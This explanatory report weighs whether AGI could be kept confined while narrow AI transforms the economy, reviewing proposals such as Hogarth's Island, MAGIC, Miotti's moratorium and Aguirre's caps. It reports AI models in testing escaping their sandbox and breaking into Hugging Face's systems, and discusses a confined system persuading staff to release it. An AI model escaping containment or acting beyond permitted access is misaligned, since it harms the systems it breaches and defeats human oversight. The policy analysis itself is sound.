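# Could AGI be built but kept confined while narrow AI transforms the economy?

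## What quarantining AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work that skilled people do. Quarantining it means building it but keeping it from having practical effects outside a defined group of people or a defined facility. Could the world do that while specialised AI, such as systems that predict protein structures or drive cars, spread through the economy? Developers now face a version of this question. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported a debate inside two leading AI companies over keeping their strongest models for internal use only.

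In this report, a "split world" is one where AGI exists in quarantine and narrow AI is used nearly everywhere else.

### AGI, narrow AI and the border between them

Here, AGI means a system that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, and narrow AI means a system that is competent in one domain or a few. Some systems are clearly narrow. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera could not make a legal move, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

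Systems that fall between the clear cases are hard to classify, because AI does not acquire human abilities in the order or proportions in which humans have them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most concrete attempt to deal with this. It defines AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", divides human cognition into ten abilities taken from a standard psychological theory of mental testing, and gives each ability ten per cent of the score. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 per cent and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57. Newer models have overtaken both, so the totals are out of date, but the scores for individual abilities are more instructive. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories.

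Whether a system like that is nearly an AGI or nowhere close depends on whether the definition requires parity with humans in every area. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of definitions, finds that those 2025 systems fail the well-educated-adult test because it requires parity across the full profile. Google DeepMind, by contrast, has described AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks" (quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel), and a system with one large gap in its abilities might well qualify under that description.

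Some critics reject human ability as the standard for general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel define general intelligence as the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment. They hold that it comes in degrees along many dimensions, and that any way of weighting those dimensions into one score is arbitrary. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further, arguing that human cognition is not general either, so matching it cannot be the mark of generality, and that speed of adaptation to new tasks would be a better measure. These criticisms seem largely right about the word "general". They make a quarantine awkward to administer, though not impossible, because whoever decides which systems to confine has to draw a line, and any line will be partly arbitrary.

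It also matters whether AGI has already been released. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Two months later, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that he had worked out with the company's model Claude. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered that there was still no car that could drive itself under all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours of practice (NDTV, *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*, 2026). If Brockman is right,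 AGI is on sale and the quarantine of AGI as such has failed. Whether developers could quarantine the stronger systems that come next remains an open question on both his view and LeCun's.

The general models on sale in late 2026 are very capable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in November with 65 points, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 and GPT-6 Astra with 57, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. The index combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and no score on it corresponds to human level. Anthropic, which sells the model, claims in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it designed three working electronic devices from scratch and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form in 30 hours.

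### Narrow by design and narrow by restriction

Some AI systems are narrow by design. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from protein data, and a driving system learns from driving data. Neither has a hidden ability to write contracts or find security flaws in software, because nothing in its training put one there.

A coding assistant or the customer-service agent on a bank's website is usually a general model made narrow by restriction. The product's instructions keep it on the subject, filters stop certain requests, and permissions limit which files and programs it can touch. The model's wider abilities remain in its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Anthropic sells one model in two versions that differ in their restrictions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with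 stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that classifiers in the public version block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, which an older model then answers.

A narrow model and a general model restricted to a narrow task can look identical to a customer, but someone who steals AlphaFold's weights gets a protein predictor, while someone who steals the weights behind a bank's assistant gets a general system. A user who gets past the assistant's filters can also use that general system temporarily.

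Making every system narrow by design may be difficult. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, observe that the most competent system in any field is now a general one, and that most specialist models are general models further trained in the specialty. They used a toy problem to test one possible reason, that some skills are hard to learn without first learning simpler ones. A small neural network sees a string of zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones at certain positions is odd or even, without being told which positions count. The hard version involves 16 positions. The easy versions involve four positions each and together cover the same 16. Within two billion training examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the hard version when the data also included the easy ones, but none of 40 did when it contained only the hard version. Training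 only on the desired skill left out the easier skills that the networks needed to learn first.

If real work is like the task Michaud and colleagues studied, a system can't practically learn some narrow skills by training on them alone. But they call the task fairly contrived, and they note that driving software works without training on a library of human text. The result shows that broad training can be necessary, but not which jobs require it.

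They also tried the reverse, training a network on two families of skills and then deleting the neurons that mattered least to the family they wanted to keep. Part of the unwanted family often came back after a little retraining, because the two families shared neurons. Additional training with a penalty that drives whole groups of weights towards zero did remove the unwanted skills robustly in their toy network. A general model with some skills removed may therefore be an option between narrowness by design and narrowness by restriction, but its engineers would have to show that those skills are gone.

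### Four degrees of quarantine

People who talk of keeping AGI locked up can mean at least four arrangements:

- **No public release.** The developer keeps the system off the open market but may supply it to chosen customers or governments.
- **Use only inside the developer.** The company's own staff use it for the company's own work.
- **Use only inside a guarded facility.** Vetted staff work with it behind physical and electronic barriers, and decide what goes out.
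- **Study only.** Researchers examine the system, and nobody puts its outputs to use.

How well each arrangement works depends on what it has to contain. The weights are the most serious loss, since a copy of the weights is a copy of the system. The system can also act on the outside world while its weights stay put. Fried recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in testing had escaped their sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People can also carry the system's answers out. The public has seen the Riemann proof without ever having access to the version of Claude that helped produce it. Knowledge of how to build the system spreads through published papers, and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

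| Arrangement | Weights | The system's actions | Its answers | Knowledge of how to build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No public release | Theft from the developer, or from any partner that holds a copy | Can reach the systems of every chosen customer | Go to chosen customers and on to whomever they serve | Papers, departing staff, partners |
| Inside the developer | Theft or a leak by staff | Can reach the company's network, and the internet if there is a connection | Leave in products, code and research | Papers, departing staff |
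| Guarded facility | Theft by an insider or a very capable intruder | Leave only through a breach, or through a person whom the system persuades | Leave when the staff approve them | Former staff, leaks |
| Study only | As for the guarded facility | As for the guarded facility | None for use; reports about the system may quote some | Research findings, and the bare fact that such a system works |

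Answers and weights are less separate than the table suggests. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's outputs, and the new model gains some of the other's ability. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic already has to defend its released models against unauthorized distillation. A quarantine that let out enough answers would gradually let out some of the system's ability too.

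"No public release" is a very weak condition, because a company could sell its AGI to every large bank in the world and still meet it. One idea under discussion, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, is to offer access to advanced systems through business, science and mathematics applications instead of releasing their full capabilities. Those applications would be narrow only because they restrict access to a confined general model, and whether to call that a quarantine is largely a matter of preference.

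An AGI could still affect the products its developer sells, even under the much stricter-sounding rule that only the developer may use it. Anthropic says Claude writes more than 90 per cent of the changes to its core codebase, according to news.at. If an internal-only AGI did that work, it would affect every product the company shipped.

Studying AGI without using it is the only arrangement that fully fits the word "quarantine." It is also the only one that would earn its owner nothing, so it is hard to see who would pay for it for long. The study-only laboratory and the guarded facility could be the same building with the same locks, and a single policy change would turn one into the other. That change would most likely come when someone inside asked the system about a disease and got a good answer.

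### Four tests for a split world

A split world has to pass four tests at the same time, and has to go on passing them for years.

Quarantining AGI would mean that neither its weights nor its own actions get past the barrier. A single failure could be permanent. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, citing an international scientific review, reports that misuse of these open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace. An AGI whose stolen weights were posted online would pose the same problem.

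**Its influence stays in.** Even if a system stayed confined, people could use its answers to redesign the world's medicines, chips and software. On a strict reading, any outside use of its answers is a failure, so only a quarantine in which the system is merely studied would qualify. On a lenient reading, staff may release a vaccine but perhaps not a business strategy, and someone has to decide which answers are allowed out. The more the economy relies on those released answers, the less of its transformation is due to narrow AI.

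**Nobody else builds and releases an equal.** This condition depends on how hard AGI is to build, which is usually measured in compute, the calculation that goes into training or running a model. The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. One chip doing a million billion operations a second would need about three thousand years for that, so developers use many chips at once. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of them at a site in Texas, Fried reports. A project that size is hard to hide, and a government can regulate it by setting a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which special rules apply.

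Competition makes a quarantine harder, though, because if one company confined its AGI, the others would still be free to release theirs. Open-weight models trail the leader. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the best of them 46 points in late October, against 58 for the top model, and its maker had not yet published the weights. The leading closed models are closer together. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) shows that Google, Meta and Anthropic held the top ten places in the last week of November on Arena, a site where users vote blind between models' answers. The leader scored 1,527, only 26 points more than the model in tenth place. Those votes reflect taste more than ability, but with OpenAI included, at least four companies are near the front. AGI is still the guiding ambition of one of them, Google DeepMind, according to its chief in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind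 chief* (2026).

**Narrow AI is enough to transform the economy.** The first three tests concern confinement, and this one concerns the economic half of the claim. "Transform" should mean a change on the scale of electricity, affecting how people work across most industries. Major progress in a single field, such as protein chemistry, would not count. It is at least conceptually possible for narrow AI to do this without AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score measures human-level AI, not "economy-level AI", and does not directly predict automation. A system can fall well short of an educated adult's full range of abilities and still do a great deal of paid work.

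Whether narrow AI could transform the economy depends on what counts as narrow. If general models behind product restrictions count, this test is much easier to pass, since businesses already buy such products. But very capable general systems would then be running throughout the economy, confined only by filters and permissions, and as they approached AGI, the arrangement would begin to fail the first test, that AGI stays confined. If only systems that are narrow by design count, there would be no general system in use that could escape, and the economic gains would have to come from AlphaFold, driving software and whatever else engineers can train on one kind of data.

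## The case for one guarded facility with narrow AI outside it

The most detailed plans for confining AGI would put the most advanced AI research in one guarded facility, make that research illegal everywhere else, and leave narrow AI alone. Their proponents believe that nobody yet knows how to make a system safe if it is far more capable than humans, and that any company that waits to find out loses ground to those that don't. If they are right, asking each company to be careful won't achieve much, but taking the research away from all of them at once might.

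### Hogarth's Island

The best-known version of this case is Hogarth (2023), *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, published in the Financial Times in April 2023. Hogarth had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, including Anthropic, and soon afterwards became chair of the British government's taskforce on advanced AI models. He described AGI as a system that can produce new scientific knowledge and do any task a human can, which is a more demanding definition than the one used here. He called it "God-like AI", meaning a superintelligent computer that develops by itself and can transform the world around it.

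Hogarth called his proposal a thought experiment. Experts would try to build God-like AI on what he named the Island, inside an air-gapped enclosure with no network connection to the outside. All other attempts to build it would be illegal. The builders could sell a system "off-island" only once it was provably safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had suggested a similar idea years before. In the Scientific American interview *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he imagined "a Manhattan Project on an island somewhere" with pay to match the top hedge funds.

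The Island was meant to change what the researchers worked on as well as where. In 2021, by Hogarth's count, the leading AGI companies employed fewer than 100 people on alignment, the effort to give AI systems goals that match human values. Investors funded work to make AI more capable, and he had found it hard to interest them in anything else. A public laboratory with no competitors could spend its time on safety without falling behind.

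Hogarth took his rules for the two kinds of AI from biology. Governments strictly control research that can make viruses more dangerous, and have at times halted it after laboratory accidents. New drugs go through clinical trials and then to a regulator. He would regulate God-like AI like the virus research and "narrowly useful AI systems" like new drugs. This is stricter on narrow AI than later plans are. If regulators took the comparison literally, a bank would need something like a clinical trial before it could use a new fraud detector, and narrow AI would take longer to transform the economy.

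Hogarth's precedent was CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which governments have run without a profit motive for about 70 years. CERN shows that states can share the cost of a very expensive research site. It is a poor guide to the rest of the plan, because its founding convention requires it to publish its results and no law stops anyone else from building a collider.

He did not expect governments to act in time. He thought the race would probably continue until a catastrophe alerted them to the danger, and he gave them until the end of 2023 to get control of the most advanced chips.

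### A consortium with the sole right to build

Later that year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) turned the thought experiment into a design for an institution in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They proposed a treaty body that would be "the only institution in the world permitted to develop advanced AI". Its member states would ban everyone else, including their own companies, from training models above a certain size.

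They suggested two thresholds for the size of a training run, measured in compute. A developer whose run reached the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, would face closer monitoring, stricter reporting and regular audits by its own government. A run that reached the upper one, the Horizon Threshold, would be illegal by default. They also suggested that cloud providers, which rent out computing power, should have to stop any run that reached 10^24 FLOP. A thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would reach that in about 12 days.

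The largest training runs of 2025 were probably more than a hundred times that limit. If governments had adopted it in 2023, it would have kept training runs at roughly their size at the time. If governments adopted it now, companies could not train replacements for the general models that businesses already use. The existing models would stay in service unless governments withdrew them.

Cloud providers would do the first round of enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that almost every AI company works with one and that the providers already track the size of training runs for business reasons, so governments would need no new monitoring system at home. The arrangement is less reassuring in the case of Google, which is both a cloud provider and a leading developer and would be policing itself. Member states would also have to verify one another's enforcement.

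A cloud provider can't stop someone who buys the chips outright. Members would therefore track AI chips through the supply chain, for instance with a "chip directory", and refuse to export chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that stayed out or cheated. In 2023 the number of buyers to watch looked small. The paper cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, a compute researcher, that probably about 30 actors worldwide could assemble enough compute to train a leading model.

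The facility would have no connection to the internet. Its scientists would pass strict background checks, submit to "lifestyle monitoring" and work in compartments, so that each knew only part of the project. Anyone who leaked secrets could go to prison, and non-compete clauses would keep former staff from doing similar work elsewhere. One proposed host is Singapore, which has the technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China.

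States that gave up their own projects would share in whatever the facility produced. Governments would therefore have some reason to pay for a confined AGI, partly for the medicines and partly because they would feel safer. The deal is most attractive to countries with no chance of winning the race, since they now face the risks of advanced AI with little say over it. It is much less attractive to the United States, which would have to close or absorb the projects of its leading companies.

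### What stays outside, and what comes out

Hausenloy and colleagues say MAGIC would not hinder most AI development. "Narrow systems focused on specific domains like medical imaging or fraud detection" could operate as before and benefit the economy.

A compute limit doesn't separate narrow systems from general ones. Under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a company could legally train a general chatbot with less compute, while a drug company that trained a protein model with more would be breaking the law. The limit roughly tracked generality in 2023 because the largest models were the general ones. As algorithms improve, developers can get the same ability from less compute, and the paper acknowledges that MAGIC would have to lower the limit over time. Each reduction would catch smaller general models but also ban more narrow systems.

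The facility would open without an AGI. Its researchers would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, the best available in 2023, and try to make equally capable versions that were easier to understand and provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable models; otherwise, they would stop and wait for new evidence.

The MAGIC proposal predicts that the first outputs to leave the facility would be scientific breakthroughs from narrow systems like AlphaFold, perhaps a cure for cancer or a way to lengthen life. Staff would check each result for safety risks before releasing it, and since knowledge is easy to copy, every member state could have it. General-purpose systems would come later, and only if MAGIC judged them safe enough. Member states could then use them across the economy, where the proposal predicts they would automate a large fraction of paid work.

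The quarantine is therefore provisional. "The aim is not absolute prohibition, but careful stewardship," the authors write, and keeping AGI inside while narrow AI operates outside would be a stage on the way to AGI everywhere. That stage would begin when AGI worked inside the facility and end when somebody declared it safe to release. It might be short, because a laboratory that built only provably safe systems would reach both points at nearly the same time. A long stage would mean that part of the plan had gone wrong, most likely that the researchers had built an AGI they could not prove safe but were unwilling to delete.

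### Why its proponents won't wait for tests

Hausenloy and colleagues reject the obvious alternative of letting companies build what they like and testing the result before release. A system might gain dangerous abilities quickly during training, before anyone has tested it, and people discovered some abilities of existing models only after millions had used them. They add that governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to engineer one.

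Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, makes the same case at greater length. Although the paper is dated 2025, its recommendations are for the AI safety summit that the British government held in November 2023. It mainly criticizes the "responsible scaling policy", a company's voluntary promise to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards as they appear. Miotti argues that testers could be sure of catching every danger only if they had a complete list of dangerous abilities and the situations in which they might appear, which nobody has. He adds that a company would have no proven way to remove a dangerous ability if a test found one. His most serious objection is that such a policy treats a model as safe until an auditor shows otherwise, while other dangerous industries must first show that their plans are safe.

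This argument gained some support in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while the models were being tested. The harm came from the testing stage itself. But the models escaped an environment that a leading developer had built to contain them, which should also worry anyone who plans to confine stronger models to a single facility.

*Taking control* keeps MAGIC and adds an emergency system and a much stricter middle tier. Officials could use the emergency system, or "kill switch", to order developers and cloud providers to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Regulators would rehearse using it every few months, and in one suggested drill the government and OpenAI would take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The middle tier would cover models between a lower "danger threshold" and an upper "moratorium threshold", which Miotti also sets at 10^24 FLOP.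 A company could train a model in this tier only after giving a regulator positive evidence that the model would be safe. Developers could carry on as usual below the danger threshold.

As examples of evidence, Miotti suggests a company might show that it knows every fact the model has learned, that the model can't deceive people of its own accord, or that getting past its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. He concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". So at present no company could get a permit, and the middle tier would be a second ban in practice.

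### Who decides that it is safe to leave

The same gap in knowledge affects the decision to let a system out of the facility. Hogarth's condition was that a system be provably safe, and MAGIC's researchers would also look for proof before they scaled up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes one line of research that aims at literal proof. Researchers would extract the algorithm that a trained network has learned, write the safety requirements in formal terms, and have a computer check a proof that the algorithm meets them. This is still a research programme, and even if the checking worked, the requirements would be hard to write, since a rule like "don't harm anyone" has no agreed formal version.

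A numerical risk limit might be easier to administer than a requirement for proof. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, a related proposal published in TIME, would leave narrow AI alone and let companies build more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 per cent a year, a figure its proponents take from nuclear reactors. Reactor engineers can base their risk estimates on decades of operating records and component failures. Nobody has comparable records for AGI, so a regulator would have little basis for accepting an estimate of 0.002 per cent over one of 2 per cent.

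Finke reviewed past agreements on nuclear, naval and biological weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none named the conditions under which the whole agreement would end. For a cap on training compute, he recommends a fixed initial period during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. He warns that companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording of any condition regardless of its purpose, and that a condition precise enough for everyone to verify may be a poor measure of the danger.

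Finke would also let a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest build of a leading AI data centre has taken. States might refuse to sign without such a clause, but it means that a ban on outside development could end four months after one major member decided it was losing.

### The costs its authors accept

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that safe methods may come slowly and perform worse, and that none of the safer designs they mention could compete with an ordinary large model given more compute. They also acknowledge that putting all the research in one facility might slow it down, since many independent groups would probably find more. They are willing to consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories instead, though this would be less secure.

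Safety research could be dangerous to share. Suppose MAGIC found a way to give a small, easier-to-understand model the abilities of a large one. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to a large model and get a far more capable one. The MAGIC proposal would therefore require research to be vetted before it is shared, even with scientists from member states.

This makes it harder to persuade countries to join. The proposal calls for every country to join the moratorium but for only a select group of people to be near the most sensitive work. Some governments would have to give up advanced AI and trust a laboratory whose research they could not see. The proposal predicts that they would join anyway for the economic benefits and the greater safety. That seems plausible for a country with no AI industry to lose, but doubtful for China, which would want to know what the Americans at the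 facility were doing.

They leave out political feasibility and the laws that a ban would need. That is understandable in a short proposal, but the omissions matter because the facility protects nobody unless the moratorium holds. *Taking control* is more specific, but optimistic. Its plan was for most of the major AI powers to sign a treaty within 12 months of the 2023 summit, and no such treaty exists. Miotti did have polls on his side, including one in which 78 per cent of British respondents wanted a "global watchdog" for powerful AI. However, his own organisation, ControlAI, had commissioned that poll, and respondents did not have to weigh the watchdog against anything they would lose.

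### The Manhattan Project comparison

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, as evidence that a large institution can keep its secrets. They write that the US military kept the project's nature secret from 1942 to 1946, even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Most of those people didn't know what they were making, so compartmentalising information seems to work with a workforce of that size.

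The rest of the record is much less encouraging. The project stayed secret from the public until August 1945, when President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima and the US government published a technical history within days. The Soviet Union had known about the bomb long before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and his colleague Theodore Hall separately passed on information. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American design on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test.

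The Fuchs case is especially troubling for a multinational laboratory because he came to Los Alamos with a British team, and the Americans relied on the British to vet him. MAGIC would take in scientists from many more countries, including rivals. Its defenders could reply that a state with a share in the results has less reason to steal them, which is true as long as the state believes it is getting its full share.

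The Manhattan Project shows that a government at war can hide an enormous project from the public and from most of the people working on it, but not that it can keep out a determined foreign power, which matters more for AGI. Stealing an AGI would also do more damage than stealing a bomb design. Soviet scientists who had the American design still needed years to build reactors and make plutonium, while someone who stole an AGI's weights would need only enough chips to run them.

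The Manhattan Project also built the bomb to be used, not confined, and the United States dropped its first one on a city three weeks after the first test. Some people who now call for an AI version have a similar purpose. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) quotes the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In its 2024 report, the commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it.

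The wartime project had nothing like MAGIC's moratorium either. The closest attempt was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal with nearly the same design as MAGIC. An international authority would have controlled the dangerous parts of nuclear technology and left safer uses to individual nations. Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for an AI treaty named after the plan, acknowledges that the plan failed. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections, penalties, or when the Americans would give up their bombs.

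Hogarth used the bomb to make a different point, that nobody can calculate whether a large AI model will cause a catastrophe. Before the first test, physicists knew enough to calculate that the explosion would almost certainly not set fire to the atmosphere. Scientists on the Island would have to start without the kind of theory that the Los Alamos scientists had of the bomb.

### From a shared laboratory to a ban

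*A Narrow Path*, a plan Miotti later co-wrote in 2024, would start by banning the development of superintelligence for 20 years, build lasting international institutions, and only then turn to "transformative AI under human control". In an online discussion of the plan, one reader suggested that its central laboratory could win over the industry by selling shares and access to its models. That might well work, but it would bring back the profit motive that Hogarth wanted to remove.

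Others have also focused on stopping development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk, while people keep the safe AI applications they already have. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an appeal from early 2026, the British peer Hunt supports a pause until scientists agree that the work can be done safely and the public accepts it.

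By September 2026 Miotti was no longer publicly arguing for the shared laboratory. *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* does not mention one. It calls for a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and stop anyone else from building it. "That does not mean a global regulator," Miotti writes. Other AI development, including work for defence and economic competitiveness, would continue.

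That month, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament that ControlAI had drafted based on this approach. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government would not support the bill but might consider narrower measures on national security. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law, as Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.

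The 2023 cap would have stopped companies well short of AGI, whereas the newer proposal targets superintelligence. Miotti now defines this as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. A system could match skilled people at most cognitive work without meeting that definition. Under ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, regulators would monitor and restrict the "precursors" to superintelligence. Depending on how they interpret "precursors," they could confine AGI or let companies keep selling it.

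## The case for narrow tools and no AGI at all

Hogarth's Island and MAGIC were both meant to end with an AGI that was safe to release. Others think people can get most of what they want from AI without an AGI, in which case there would be no AGI to confine. The most detailed policy plan of this kind is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies.

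### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre breaks AGI into three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without much supervision. Generality is breadth, including doing tasks the system wasn't trained for and learning new ones. Intelligence is competence at whatever the system does. He reserves "full" AGI for a system that has all three and performs at or above the level of top human experts, which is a higher standard than matching skilled people.

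A system that lacks one of the three properties has a limit people can rely on. A chess program can only make chess moves, even though nobody can predict which one it will make next. If a brilliant general adviser only answers questions, a person still decides whether to act on its advice. An assistant that acts on its own across many tasks but isn't very clever can do only limited damage. A system with all three properties has none of these limits. It could do any job people do at a computer, and Aguirre expects its owners would end up ceding power to it.

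He doesn't claim that tools are safe, and compares them to a chainsaw and AGI to a pet tiger. He also concedes that the properties are hard to separate, because pushing one very far tends to raise the others. If useful tools usually turn into agents, systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal, his plan may not work.

### Caps, liability and licences

Aguirre would cap both total compute and speed. No AI output could take more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, including training, and no system could run at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The first cap is a thousand times the limit proposed for MAGIC, and no company had trained a model with that much compute when he wrote. He intends the caps to prevent superintelligence, but concedes that a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent an AGI that could disrupt society.

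The speed limit is tighter for some models than for others. By Aguirre's figures, 10^20 FLOP per second would run about 30,000 copies of the original GPT-4 at the speed of human thought. OpenAI's o3 reasons at length before it answers, so the same computing power would run only one copy at about human speed on a set of abstract puzzles. The training cap, like MAGIC's, might also have to come down over time. Aguirre cites a study which found that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, five years from now 10^25 FLOP would achieve what takes 10^27 today.

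Under his accounting rules, the compute that went into a model also counts toward the total of any model distilled from it. A company therefore couldn't train an enormous model in a guarded facility, distil it into a small one and sell the small one as if it were under the cap.

For AGI itself, Aguirre relies first on liability, because a legislature can clarify the law faster than it can set up a regulator. The developer of a system with all three properties would be liable for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove negligence. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, and criminally liable in the worst cases. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow or passive, used less than a tenth of the compute cap, or was provably controllable.

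A system would count as narrow only if its makers designed and trained it for a fixed, limited set of tasks. A bank's assistant built on a general model wouldn't be narrow, however strict its filters, though it might be weak or passive.

Lawsuits come after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe. Aguirre accepts that liability is unsuited to dangers on that scale, so he also proposes licences. Many of them would require a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

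| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in none of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on the risk and use; possibly a safety case |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | A safety case and independent audits |
| Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | A guarantee that the risk is below a set level, a permanent off switch and other safeguards |
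| Over either compute cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until states agree to lift the cap |

So Aguirre's proposal wouldn't completely ban AGI, because a developer could build AGI under the caps if it could guarantee that the risk was low enough. For now, this requirement would amount to a ban, as would Miotti's permits.

### A car, a protein predictor and GPT-6 Astra

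A driverless car is autonomous but can only drive. Aguirre says it should stay under existing regulation, with no extra liability, but his tiers are less clear. He counts a system as strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A car that drives as well as a professional is therefore strong in both autonomy and intelligence, and its maker would have to register the training and pay for audits. A mediocre driving system would face lighter rules than an excellent one. That is odd as road safety policy, but the tiers mainly address the danger of losing control of a system, not bad driving.

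AlphaFold is much easier to classify. It is strong only in intelligence, so its makers could train it without telling anyone, and a regulator might not ask for a safety case. By Aguirre's figures, it used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, or roughly one five-millionth of the training cap. He would, however, apply stricter rules to a narrow model with expert knowledge of viruses, even if it takes no action itself.

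GPT-6 Astra is a current general agent. Aguirre already counts GPT-4 as strong in generality and o3 as strong in intelligence. His remaining criterion is autonomy, which a system meets if it can do long or complex real-world tasks without much supervision, or if someone could easily adapt it to do them. OpenAI's models were autonomous enough to break into Hugging Face's systems. Under his proposal, Astra would therefore need official approval before training and a guarantee before release. It may also exceed the cap of 10^27 FLOP, which 100,000 chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would reach in under four months.

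In March 2025 the plan would mostly have stopped companies from building new systems, but a government that adopted it now would have to take existing products off the market. Aguirre thought people could probably manage AI tools if they stayed about as capable as the best systems of early 2025, and developers have since gone well past that level.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, also argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that nobody needs an AGI agent, but he expects far more capable AI than Aguirre would allow. He objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind with goals, and looks instead at how people make AI and what they use it for. Developers build systems that provide services by performing tasks. A translation service might draw on broad knowledge of the world to translate better than any human, but it would still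 provide only translation.

Drexler thinks a collection of such services could do everything a general agent could, and one of his chapters is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". AI research consists of tasks such as designing, training and testing systems, which specialised tools can take over. As they do, research speeds up and can produce better research tools, along with new services that customers order when no existing one can do a job. The collection as a whole becomes general, though no single part needs broad goals or has to rewrite its own code.

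Aguirre cites Drexler's model as a way to combine limited components into a system that is general and highly capable only as a whole, and whose workings people can understand. But he would still cap the whole system, while Drexler expects superintelligent services for nearly every task and thinks human oversight need not slow the research that produces them.

The two plans would conflict because of Aguirre's accounting rules. For each output, he counts the compute behind every AI system that contributed to it, back to the last point where a person made a significant change. Under Drexler's plan, services would repeatedly help build other services while people supervised from outside the process, so the count would keep rising until new services were illegal.

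It would also be hard to say whether Drexler's world contained AGI. No single service would match a skilled person across most cognitive work, but anyone with access to all of them would have that ability and more. Confining an AGI agent in such a world would protect people from the agent's goals, but its abilities would already be available through the services. Drexler acknowledges that the services would carry plenty of risks of their own, such as helping people with bad intentions and making dangerous agents easier to build.

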